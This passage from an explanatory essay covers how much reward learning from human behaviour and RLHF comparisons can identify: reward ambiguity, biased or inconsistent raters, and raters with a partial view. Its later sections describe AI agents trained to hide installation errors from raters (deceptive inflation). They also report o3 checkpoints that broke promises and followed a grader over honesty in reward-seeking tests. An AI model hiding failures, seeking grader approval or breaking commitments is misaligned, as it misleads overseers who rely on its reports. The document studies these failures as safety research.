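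This applies to any source of feedback that depends only on each action's average value, including the standard models of demonstrations. It does not apply to comparisons in which raters see whether X or Y happened, because rewards of 484 and −476 would lead them to very different choices.

The result also depends on letting the reward refer to the next state. If the reward may depend only on the current state and the action, X and Y can't have separate rewards, and this freedom disappears. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier work made such an assumption. Whether it is reasonable depends on the task. People who water a plant usually care whether it grows, and a reward that refers only to the watering would miss this. The assumption also doesn't remove the freedom in the example with two routes,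 because each action there has one certain result, so the rewards can be attached to the actions instead.

The rival rewards are extreme. The theorem puts no limit on their size, but a developer could. If rewards in the example had to lie between −10 and 10, the average after the shift would be between 2.8 and 5.2. A small change in the odds could then do only modest damage, at least per step.

### Observing people in several environments

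A developer can deliberately change the environment to expose the difference between two rewards. In the example, the developer would only need to make the episode end at A and watch which way a person goes. Someone with the finish reward would go through B, while someone with the arrival reward would go to A. More episodes of the original kind could never have revealed this difference, so the uncertainty was mechanism-reducible.

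Amin and Singh distinguish the ambiguity that such experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't. Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes no behaviour in any environment their model allows, so they treat the resulting reward functions as equivalent. The zero reward also fits any behaviour. They prove that a learner who can choose the environments freely can remove all the remaining ambiguity with a logarithmic number of experiments. Each experiment adds inequalities, and only the reward functions that satisfy all of them remain possible. If the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the one that looks most informative at each stage is close to optimal.

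Human cooperation does not replace the need for varied environments. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a proposal in which the person and the AI act together, so that the person can actively resolve the AI's uncertainty. They note that the ambiguity remains because the proposal considers a single environment.

Two environments can be enough if people's behaviour is noisy in a known way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents who favour better actions but keep some variety in what they do. One such agent's policy π fits every reward function of the form

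f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′)

where λ measures the taste for variety, T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over the possible next states, and v can be any function of the state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one, and the 10 values of v stay free. They are the agent's expectations about the future, which one policy cannot separate from the immediate rewards. A second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor, or sufficiently different transition probabilities, supplies enough further equations to fix everything except a constant.

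A developer can check whether two environments differ enough before observing any behaviour in them. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stack the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, with one row of blocks for each action. Observing two agents identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of the combined matrix (its number of independent columns) is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. This check could prevent an experiment that was bound to be uninformative, but it requires accurate transition probabilities because small errors can change the rank.

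Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments we observe people in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own previous value. Suppose we add a bonus for sunny days to someone's reward function. They can't affect the weather, so the bonus changes none of their choices in any environment. This ambiguity is harmless if the AI can't affect the weather either. But an AI with more power than the people it learned from might act on preferences that their behaviour could never have revealed.

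Developers often don't need to identify the reward function fully. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which rewards learned from two environments produce an optimal policy in a third, even though several reward functions still fit. They show that restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features makes it easier to identify because there are fewer numbers to find, though this helps only if the features include what people care about.

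### How far this carries over to language models

In standard RLHF, a language model's episode ends after a single response. The episode has no intermediate state that a potential could attach to, so the finish reward can't be confused with the arrival reward. Knox and colleagues' problem with the discount factor exists in principle, but it has no effect while the AI is maximising the score of one response.

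The comparisons still leave a separate constant for each prompt undetermined. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for medical questions and 50 to every score for poems would leave all their predicted choices unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues centre the scores, which fixes one constant for the whole reward model but leaves the differences between prompts open. This is harmless if the AI handles each prompt separately. In a long conversation, however, the AI's replies influence what the user asks next. If a developer trained it to maximise the total score over the conversation, it could gain by steering people from medicine to poetry, though no rater expressed a preference between the two. The developer would also have to choose a discount factor without guidance from the comparisons.

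The example with two routes also applies when an AI works through a task in many steps and raters judge only the finished result. Suppose it writes tests for a program and then fixes the program. Judgements of the finished work don't show whether the tests are valuable in themselves or only because they lead to a working program. If the AI later has time for only half the task, the best use of that time may depend on which is true. The same ambiguity arises if a developer divides a response's score among its words and the response can be cut short.

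The proofs do not transfer directly to language models. They assume a finite list of states, known transition probabilities and unlimited data, and nobody could compute Rolland and colleagues' rank condition for all the conversations a language model might have. A developer can still vary the situations that raters see, for instance by stopping some tasks early, starting others from half-finished work and asking raters to compare tasks of different lengths. Each of these changes would distinguish between rewards in the small examples above. For a language model, they would reduce only the ambiguities that the new comparisons test, and the developer has no complete list of those that remain.

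## Inferring values from people who make systematic mistakes

The proofs in the previous section show how much ambiguity remains even when the developer knows exactly how people's choices depend on their rewards. In practice nobody knows this. People misjudge probabilities, plan badly and give in to temptation, and a developer who misunderstands these habits will misread what people want.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed that people plan well might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and finish late. Most of us would say that the student underestimated the work, but both explanations fit the same behaviour.

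### A reward and a planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy π. The planner contains all of a person's skill and all of their biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if

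p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. Watching the person for longer or in new environments would therefore add nothing. New environments helped in the previous section only because the developer knew how people plan.

Even this much knowledge does not rule out any reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The table shows three simple pairs of planner and reward function that fit any person.

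| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake |
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they least want |

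An AI that maximised the reward in the top row would copy the person, mistakes included. With a reward of zero, it would have no reason to prefer any action. With the reward in the bottom row, it would do anything except what the person does.

Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative. Then (−p, −R) also produces the same behaviour as the true pair, (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. The negated pair describes the person in the first section who wants bluntness but always picks the opposite of what they want. An AI that inferred it would work towards whatever the person likes least.

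The AI can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that for every policy the AI could follow, some reward function makes the policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, the AI can't rule out that reward function.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the true one

These rival accounts seem far-fetched, and when far-fetched theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would pick out the true pair. They measured the complexity K(x) of an object x as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

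Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. Its program becomes a program for π with one more instruction, which is to run p on R. A program for π, in turn, needs only a few more instructions to produce any pair in the table. For example, we can tell it to return π whatever the reward and set the reward to zero. So

K(pair in the table) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the added instructions. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the ones in the table, and this includes the true pair.

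The size of the gap in complexity matters because a standard simplicity prior halves a candidate's probability for each extra bit of program. A gap of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1. If the true pair were the simplest by that margin, Occam's razor would favor it over the table's pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that the true pair is more complex than these rivals, which they present as a conjecture and support with an informal argument.

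Part of their argument is that the true pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, so describing the pair requires many choices that the behaviour does not determine. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

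These points show that the true pair is complex, but what matters is whether it is more complex than human behaviour, which is also extremely complex. If brains worked by passing a reward to a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might do the same, and describing the true pair would require no extra information. The conjecture is plausible mainly because brains probably have no such clean division, so a description of the pair would have to add information about where to separate the planner from the reward.

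The argument about the mirror image doesn't depend on the conjecture. Engineers often write goals as costs to minimise, and a program that minimises costs doesn't have to be longer than one that maximises rewards. We therefore can't tell from the program's length whether the person wants more or less of the quantity it calculates. The true pair could be a few bits simpler than its mirror image in one programming language and a few bits more complex in another.

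The choice of language affects the other comparisons too. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true pair. Occam's razor would then select that pair, but only because the designer already knew the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like negation are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

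Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Counting both running time and length still allows the planner that ignores its reward, since it runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table. But one could then use the zero reward in some situations and the reward for doing exactly what the person does in the rest, which allows the complexity to be divided between planner and reward in any proportion.

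None of this affects predictions of what a person will do, because all the pairs make the same predictions. It matters when an AI is supposed to achieve what the person wants better than the person can. No amount of data about behaviour is enough for that, so the developer has to add an assumption about how people make mistakes.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong's essay *Is my result wrong* attributes this to assumptions that humans share because they evolved similar ways of reading one another. Two observers therefore usually reach the same conclusion, and the person they are watching often confirms it. Developers routinely use these assumptions. For example, someone who builds a clickbait detector has to decide which headlines people click on without really wanting to read the article, and click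 records don't contain that judgement.

For everyday feedback on chatbots, the shared assumptions are enough to dismiss the far-fetched pairs. Hardly anyone believes that raters want the opposite of everything they choose. The assumptions are less useful for questions on which people have no common view, such as how much of a rater's liking for detailed answers is a mistake. According to the essay, the assumptions also work only in typical situations and differ somewhat between cultures, so they may fail for an AI that changes the world in unfamiliar ways.

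A more systematic approach is to learn people's biases from tasks where their goals are known. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents moving around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The researchers first trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how an agent plans. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour in 1,000 other grids.

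Averaged over 12 kinds of agent, the inferred rewards were good enough to obtain 90% of the maximum reward. Training the network to model perfect planning gave 67%, and training it to model random mistakes that become rarer the more reward they lose gave 80%. A version without any known rewards, in which the network started with a model of near-perfect planning and then adjusted it, reached 86%. When Shah and colleagues removed that starting point, the result dropped to about 3%. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this drop when a learner has almost no built-in assumptions about the planner.

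Shah and colleagues were still disappointed because the network planned imprecisely. For an agent that made no mistakes, an exact planning algorithm earned 98% and the learned planner 87%. The exact algorithm also did better on all five biased agents whose choices weren't random, even though it ignored their biases. But when the agents' choices were partly random, it did worse than the learned planner on five out of six, and on two of them it earned only 9%. Exact planning with the wrong model of a person can therefore do far worse than approximate planning with a better model.

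These experiments involved no real people, and the method depends on two conditions that are hard to guarantee outside a simulation. The developer must know what people were trying to do in the training tasks, and people must make the same mistakes in the tasks that matter. Shah and colleagues call the second condition a very strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb in different domains.

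Developers could also use what people say about their own mistakes. Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* considers someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. If we assume that expressions of regret are true, this person prefers the sword. But their words also fit a perverse account in which they want the sword, want to hide this, and fail every time they try to lie. If they also go out of their way to get the sword, the perverse account has to combine sensible actions with perverse speech. This makes it more complicated, so a preference for simplicity starts to be useful.

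Stated regret isn't always genuine. Someone who thanks a beloved aunt for an iPhone may just be polite. The developer then needs a rule for when to believe people, and if that rule is complicated, simplicity favours the sensible account less clearly. Asking people which of their regrets are genuine could help, but only if we assume their answers are true. That assumption seems reasonable in familiar situations. But *Why we need a theory of human values* points out that in unprecedented situations, people's choices, stated wishes and regrets might all conflict with one another.

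We might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's reasoning, we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's confidence. We would still need to work out what the parts of her reasoning refer to, which is hard when the reasoning happens in a human brain.

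### Growing more certain of the wrong answer

Using the Bradley-Terry model means assuming that all of people's mistakes are random. If raters also err in a consistent direction, the preferences inferred with the model will include that error.

Suppose people do not care about length, but longer replies look more helpful, and raters pick the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 60% only if the longer reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. We can compare this candidate with the true one, in which length is worth nothing and the formula predicts a coin toss. Each answer moves the log odds towards the wrong candidate by an average of

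0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02

If the odds start out even, 100 answers will typically raise them to about 7 to 1 in favour of the wrong candidate, and 1,000 answers to more than 500 million to 1. An AI trained on the result would choose a long reply over a short one that was better by 0.3.

More generally, as data accumulate, the learner settles on the candidate whose predictions are closest, in KL divergence, to the answers people give. If all the candidates share a wrong model of the rater, the closest one can still be far from what people want. The learner's uncertainty shrinks anyway, because it measures only how well the data separate the candidates from one another.

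A developer could add raters' length bias to the model. Let w be how much people value length, and b how much length sways them for no good reason. Raters' choices depend only on w + b, so even unlimited ratings would show only that the sum is 0.41, and the model would stay uncertain about w. A model that assumes b is zero would wrongly become certain that w is 0.41.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluations that control for length. Comparing replies of equal length keeps the bias out of judgements about accuracy or tone, but it gives no information about w. To separate w from b, the developer could follow Shah and colleagues and use a task with a known goal. If raters are told to pick the more accurate of two equally accurate replies and choose the longer one 60% of the time, then b is 0.41 for that task. If b is the same when people judge replies in the ordinary way, then w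 is zero. But b may vary even for one person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort their answers, but does not demonstrate it.

Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong a model of a person can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable, given unlimited observations of the person's behaviour. If a developer assumes the person chooses perfectly, any error in that assumption makes the inferred reward unreliable. A developer who instead assumes that people choose better actions more often, following a formula like Bradley-Terry's, can be wrong about the formula and still find the best policy, provided the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. But to rank all policies correctly, the developer can be wrong only about the overall level of noise.

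This result about the best policy does not carry over to comparisons of pairs. Suppose A is the best of three replies, B is second and C is worst, but A's advantages are hard to notice. Raters prefer A to B in 51 of 100 comparisons, A to C in 51 of 100, and B to C in 99 of 100. The majority is right about every pair, but B wins 148 comparisons in total and A only 102. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their total wins, so it puts B first. A larger sample with the same proportions would increase the statistical confidence in that ranking.

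Other errors are worse. If the developer is even slightly wrong about how heavily people discount the future, or about the chances that an action leads to a given result, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one for some reward functions. Skalse and Abate found this surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They also proved that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can have large effects, though that proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between all outcomes, who may be rare. These results all describe worst cases, but Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. A better model of the rater is therefore worth having even if it is imperfect.

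### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

So far we have assumed that people have a true reward to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings do not record a preference. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and may give an almost unrelated answer when asked again months later.

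Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the 136, the exchanges were identical. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

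They classified 25 of those 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the content gave people no basis for a preference. In another 14, people seemed to construct a preference on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four more cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only repeated ratings that differed widely. In four-fifths of the near-identical pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other.

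Wording also affected answers. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Such inconsistency would average out if it were random, but in PluriHarms it was correlated with the harm scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This does not show that the consistent raters were right, and part of the correlation may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent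 raters would produce better reward models.

Both datasets use numerical scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. They are more concerned about value-laden and unfamiliar questions. The pair with a zero reward seemed absurd as an account of a whole person, but it may describe some ratings on these questions quite well. If people answer at random, a reward model will learn to treat the options as equally good, which may do little harm, but if their answers depend on the wording, it will learn a preference about wording that nobody holds.

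Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some questions, rewording others and changing the order of the options to find out which answers are stable. These checks would catch the person who rated "Hello". But a rater who always favours the longer reply, or one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader, would pass them by giving the same answer every time.

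## Raters who see only part of what the AI did

Raters can misjudge a reply they see in full, for example by favouring length, but they also have to judge work they can't see. When ChatGPT browses the web, users see its answer but not the pages it read, and their thumbs up or down may still go into training. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what the AI did.

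Their raters are otherwise close to ideal, in that they know what they want and follow the Bradley-Terry rule. If they saw everything the AI did, unlimited comparisons would reveal the best policy, as Skalse and colleagues proved for complete episodes. If they see only part of what happened, they have to guess the rest, so they compare what they believe the AI did.

### An installation that fails quietly

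In one of the paper's examples, an AI installs software on a user's computer. It first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10, and failure subtracts 5. The rater sees only a log, and the AI can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. Suppose the user dislikes having errors hidden, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

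If the log includes the drivers but not CUDA, the AI may have stopped, for a total of 1, or it may have failed and hidden the failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely will value the log at −2. A failure that appears in the log has a total of −4, so hiding a failure makes the result look 2 points better when it is 1 point worse.

If the installation succeeds half the time, the averages are:

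| Policy | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited data, it learns the numbers in the right-hand column and trains the AI to hide errors. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimates of 3.5 and 4.5 more precise.

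A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If the rater thinks there is more than a 5/6 chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, silence looks worse than an admitted failure, and the AI does better by logging errors. When Lang and colleagues ran the example with simulated raters, the AI switched policies at the level of suspicion they had calculated.

They also prove that a rater who reasons perfectly and knows the AI's exact policy will be right about the policy's average value. In the example, a rater who knew that the AI always tries CUDA and hides errors would take silence as proof of failure and correctly value the policy at 3. But real raters don't know the policy in advance, and it changes during training.

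### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An episode's overestimation error is how much better it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. Its underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is, again with a minimum of zero. Averaging over episodes gives both errors for a whole policy. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the best one:

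- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it looks better to the rater.
- A policy shows overjustification if its underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and its true value is also lower.

In the table, hiding errors is deceptive inflation. A hidden failure looks 3 points better than it is and happens half the time, so the average overestimation error is 1.5. If the AI logs errors instead, the average is zero. The definition doesn't require the AI to intend to deceive.

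As an example of overjustification, suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the AI to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the visible failure shows that the AI isn't hiding one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

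They prove that if what raters see depends only on what happened, with no randomness, any suboptimal policy that RLHF selects in this way must show at least one of the two failures. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The selected policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is actually worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so raters must overestimate the selected policy more than the best one or underestimate it less.

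Raters can't always avoid the problem by answering more cleverly, because sometimes no way of ranking what they see leads the AI to the best option. For example, an AI might choose between a good option that visibly fails once in a hundred attempts and a mediocre one that never visibly fails. Except when the good option visibly fails, the two look the same to raters. If raters prefer that appearance to a visible failure, standard RLHF favours the mediocre option, which produces it every time. If they prefer the visible failure, standard RLHF favours failing on purpose.

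### What unlimited comparisons leave open

A developer could try to correct for the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues ask how much this could help if the developer knew exactly what the rater believes after every possible observation.

Let G be the list of true totals (returns), with one entry for each possible episode. Let B be a matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each episode, where each entry is the probability the rater gives to that episode after that observation. The product BG then lists how good each observation looks, and the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these values in place of the true returns. Unlimited comparisons therefore reveal BG up to a constant. A rival list of returns fits all of them exactly when it has the form

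G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

where c is a constant. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that the rater's beliefs average out to zero, so that BG′ = 0. The matrix Γ (capital gamma) adds up the rewards of the states in an episode, and its image, im Γ, contains every list of returns that some reward function could produce. The changes that meet both conditions are what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. If raters see everything, B is the identity matrix, its kernel contains only zero, and the ambiguity disappears.

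In the CUDA example it doesn't disappear. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI had switched error messages off. Suppose the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely. The true return is 11 in both. A rival reward function gives 12 to success with errors switched off and 10 to success with errors logged. The average is still 11, so every comparison has the same probability as before. But under the rival function, hiding errors is worth (12 − 5)/2 = 3.5 and logging them is worth (10 − 4)/2 = 3, while their true values are 3 and 3.5.

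An AI trained on this rival reward function would hide errors even though the developer had modelled the rater perfectly. Limiting rewards to a sensible range would not exclude the rival, because it isn't extreme. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change the best policy even in the original environment.

### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

In the paper's second example, an AI installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Installing NumPy successfully is worth 5 and failing is worth -1. The log shows only errors by default, so if no error appears, the AI either installed NumPy or never tried. A rater who sees no error and is 90% sure that NumPy was installed will overvalue stopping after Python by 4.5. Standard RLHF then trains the AI to skip NumPy, because the rater gives it credit for an installation it never attempted.

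Here, knowing the rater's beliefs is enough to recover the true reward. From episodes in which the AI tries NumPy before Python, the developer can learn how much a visible failure lowers the return. Adding that amount back to the return from episodes where Python succeeds and NumPy visibly fails gives the value of installing Python and stopping. Silence looks 4.5 better than stopping, and the rater is 90% sure of success, so success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5. This calculation assumes that returns are sums of rewards and that a visible failure lowers the return by the same amount in both kinds of episode.

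Ambiguity can also disappear when the same unseen events occur in different proportions. Lang and colleagues describe two states that look identical to the rater but tend to last for different lengths of time. After a short stay, the rater thinks one state is more likely, and after a longer stay, the rater thinks both are equally likely. The rater's feedback in these two cases gives two equations for the two unknown rewards.

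In a small test with simulated raters, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that used the rater's beliefs, in two settings of each of the two examples. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, and the corrected version found it in three. The corrected version failed in the CUDA setting shown in the table, where the AI still hid errors. The theory predicted leftover ambiguity in the other CUDA setting too, and they attribute the corrected version's success there to luck. They also give a case where standard RLHF finds the best policy but optimizing some of the rewards that fit a correct model of the rater does not. When ambiguity remains, the developer needs some further reason to choose among the rewards that fit.

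If there is no ambiguity, the developer's model of the rater does not have to be exact, because small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns. It is less clear how anyone would obtain B for a real rater, who doesn't assign a probability to every sequence of events on a computer.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests modelling what raters believe about features of the AI's output, such as whether code is valid or has a security flaw. Suppose a rater sees several blocks of code and never notices a flaw. Their ratings then give no information about how bad flaws are, and even a reward function that favours flaws fits the ratings perfectly. Now suppose the rater gives 4 to a block that seems valid and −3 to a similar one with a flaw they noticed, so the flaw lowers the rating by 7. If the developer knows that the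 first block has the same flaw and the rater missed it, they can subtract 7 from its rating to get its true value, which is also −3.

The developer can therefore use a flaw the rater noticed to correct ratings of code where the rater missed one. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the developer can write the true features of every possible output as a weighted sum of the features that the rater perceived in the outputs they rated. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to represent what raters believe, but only as a starting point for experiments.

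### Approval and goodness as rival hypotheses

The training signal can be read simply as "do what the rater approves" or as "do what is good". Approval corresponds to how good an episode looks, and goodness to its true return. Wherever raters judge correctly, both readings predict the same labels, so collecting more of those labels can't help us tell them apart.

Where raters judge wrongly, the labels favour the approval account over the goodness account. In the CUDA example, a hidden failure looks worth −2 to the rater and a logged one −4, so the approval account predicts that the rater will choose the hidden failure 88% of the time. Their true returns are −5 and −4, so the goodness account predicts 27%. Ten typical answers, nine of them for the hidden failure, multiply the odds in favour of the approval account by about 7,000. A developer who corrected for the rater's beliefs could use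 the same answers as evidence about goodness, but standard RLHF makes no such correction.

The labels also don't determine whether a trained AI has learned to care about good work or about approval. The two kinds of AI will behave the same way as long as the rater rewards good work, so a developer can tell them apart only in a situation where they would act differently.

### Testing what o3 had learned

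In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such situations for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The judge was a grader, an automatic process that scores outputs during training, instead of a human rater. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They tested four versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that trained for capabilities, with no safety training.

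They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as if certain facts were true. The documents described what the grader and others preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences. They did this rather than state the grader's preference in the prompt because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

Each copy learned two opposite preferences. In one copy, for instance, the grader wanted double quotes in code and users wanted single quotes. In a second copy the preferences were the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking was the difference between the two copies:

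gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when users want them

The opposition matters because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. In early trials, one model learned that EU law favoured a coding style and inferred that OpenAI's leadership favoured it too.

The full experiment used three harmless choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law as a control. Højmark and colleagues used 36 copies of each version of o3 to cover every pair of parties in both directions, and ran them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on some evaluations, but results were mixed on others.

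They then studied honesty instead of coding style. In this test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
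| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developer would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column. Both versions broke it less often there, by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues got this result without collecting more labels. They changed what the model believed about its situation so that pleasing the grader and following the developer required different actions. In the route example, ending episodes at A similarly revealed which reward a person had. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary, includes an unusually direct example. A user asked for a random odd number, stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a late version of o3 answered 4.

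To check the method, the team trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three evaluations, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader by the method's measure. The team attributes this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader. The team also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

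The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. If one party's documents were more convincing, that could have favoured it throughout, but it wouldn't explain why the same documents had a larger effect on later versions. A small gap would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have recalled the documents.

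Detecting reward-seeking in a model doesn't remove it. If developers penalise the model for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader rewards honesty. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as a model that shares the developer's aims, so training on that score won't correct the reward-seeking.

### Better evidence for raters

The most direct remedy is to show raters more. In the CUDA example, raters who saw every command and error message could tell a successful installation with errors switched off from one with errors left on. If both are really worth 11, raters will choose each half the time. Under the rival with returns of 12 and 10, they would choose the one with errors switched off 88% of the time. A few dozen answers would probably show which is right. The remedy requires records that the AI can't alter and raters with the time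 and skill to read them. Since full records take a lot of work to check, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few fully informed judgements with many that take less work.

Raters could also get help judging, for example by asking the AI what it did. This works only if its answers reflect what it knows, including facts that would lower its score. Developers would need a way to read the AI's beliefs and translate them into terms people understand, which Lang and colleagues note is still an unsolved problem. A second AI could do the checking instead, but if its training rewarded answers that merely satisfied raters, it might miss or excuse the same failures.

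Checking outcomes later can expose mistakes that looked like successes. *RLHS* (2025) examines what users decide after an interaction and how well those decisions turn out for them, and proposes simulating this hindsight to improve feedback. The consequences have to be visible and traceable to what the AI did, and developers must either wait for them or simulate them accurately. For example, if a CUDA installation failed and the rater didn't see it, running a program that needs CUDA would reveal the failure the next day. But if the installation succeeded with error messages switched off, this check would not reveal that they were off, because the program runs either way.

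## Raters who want different things

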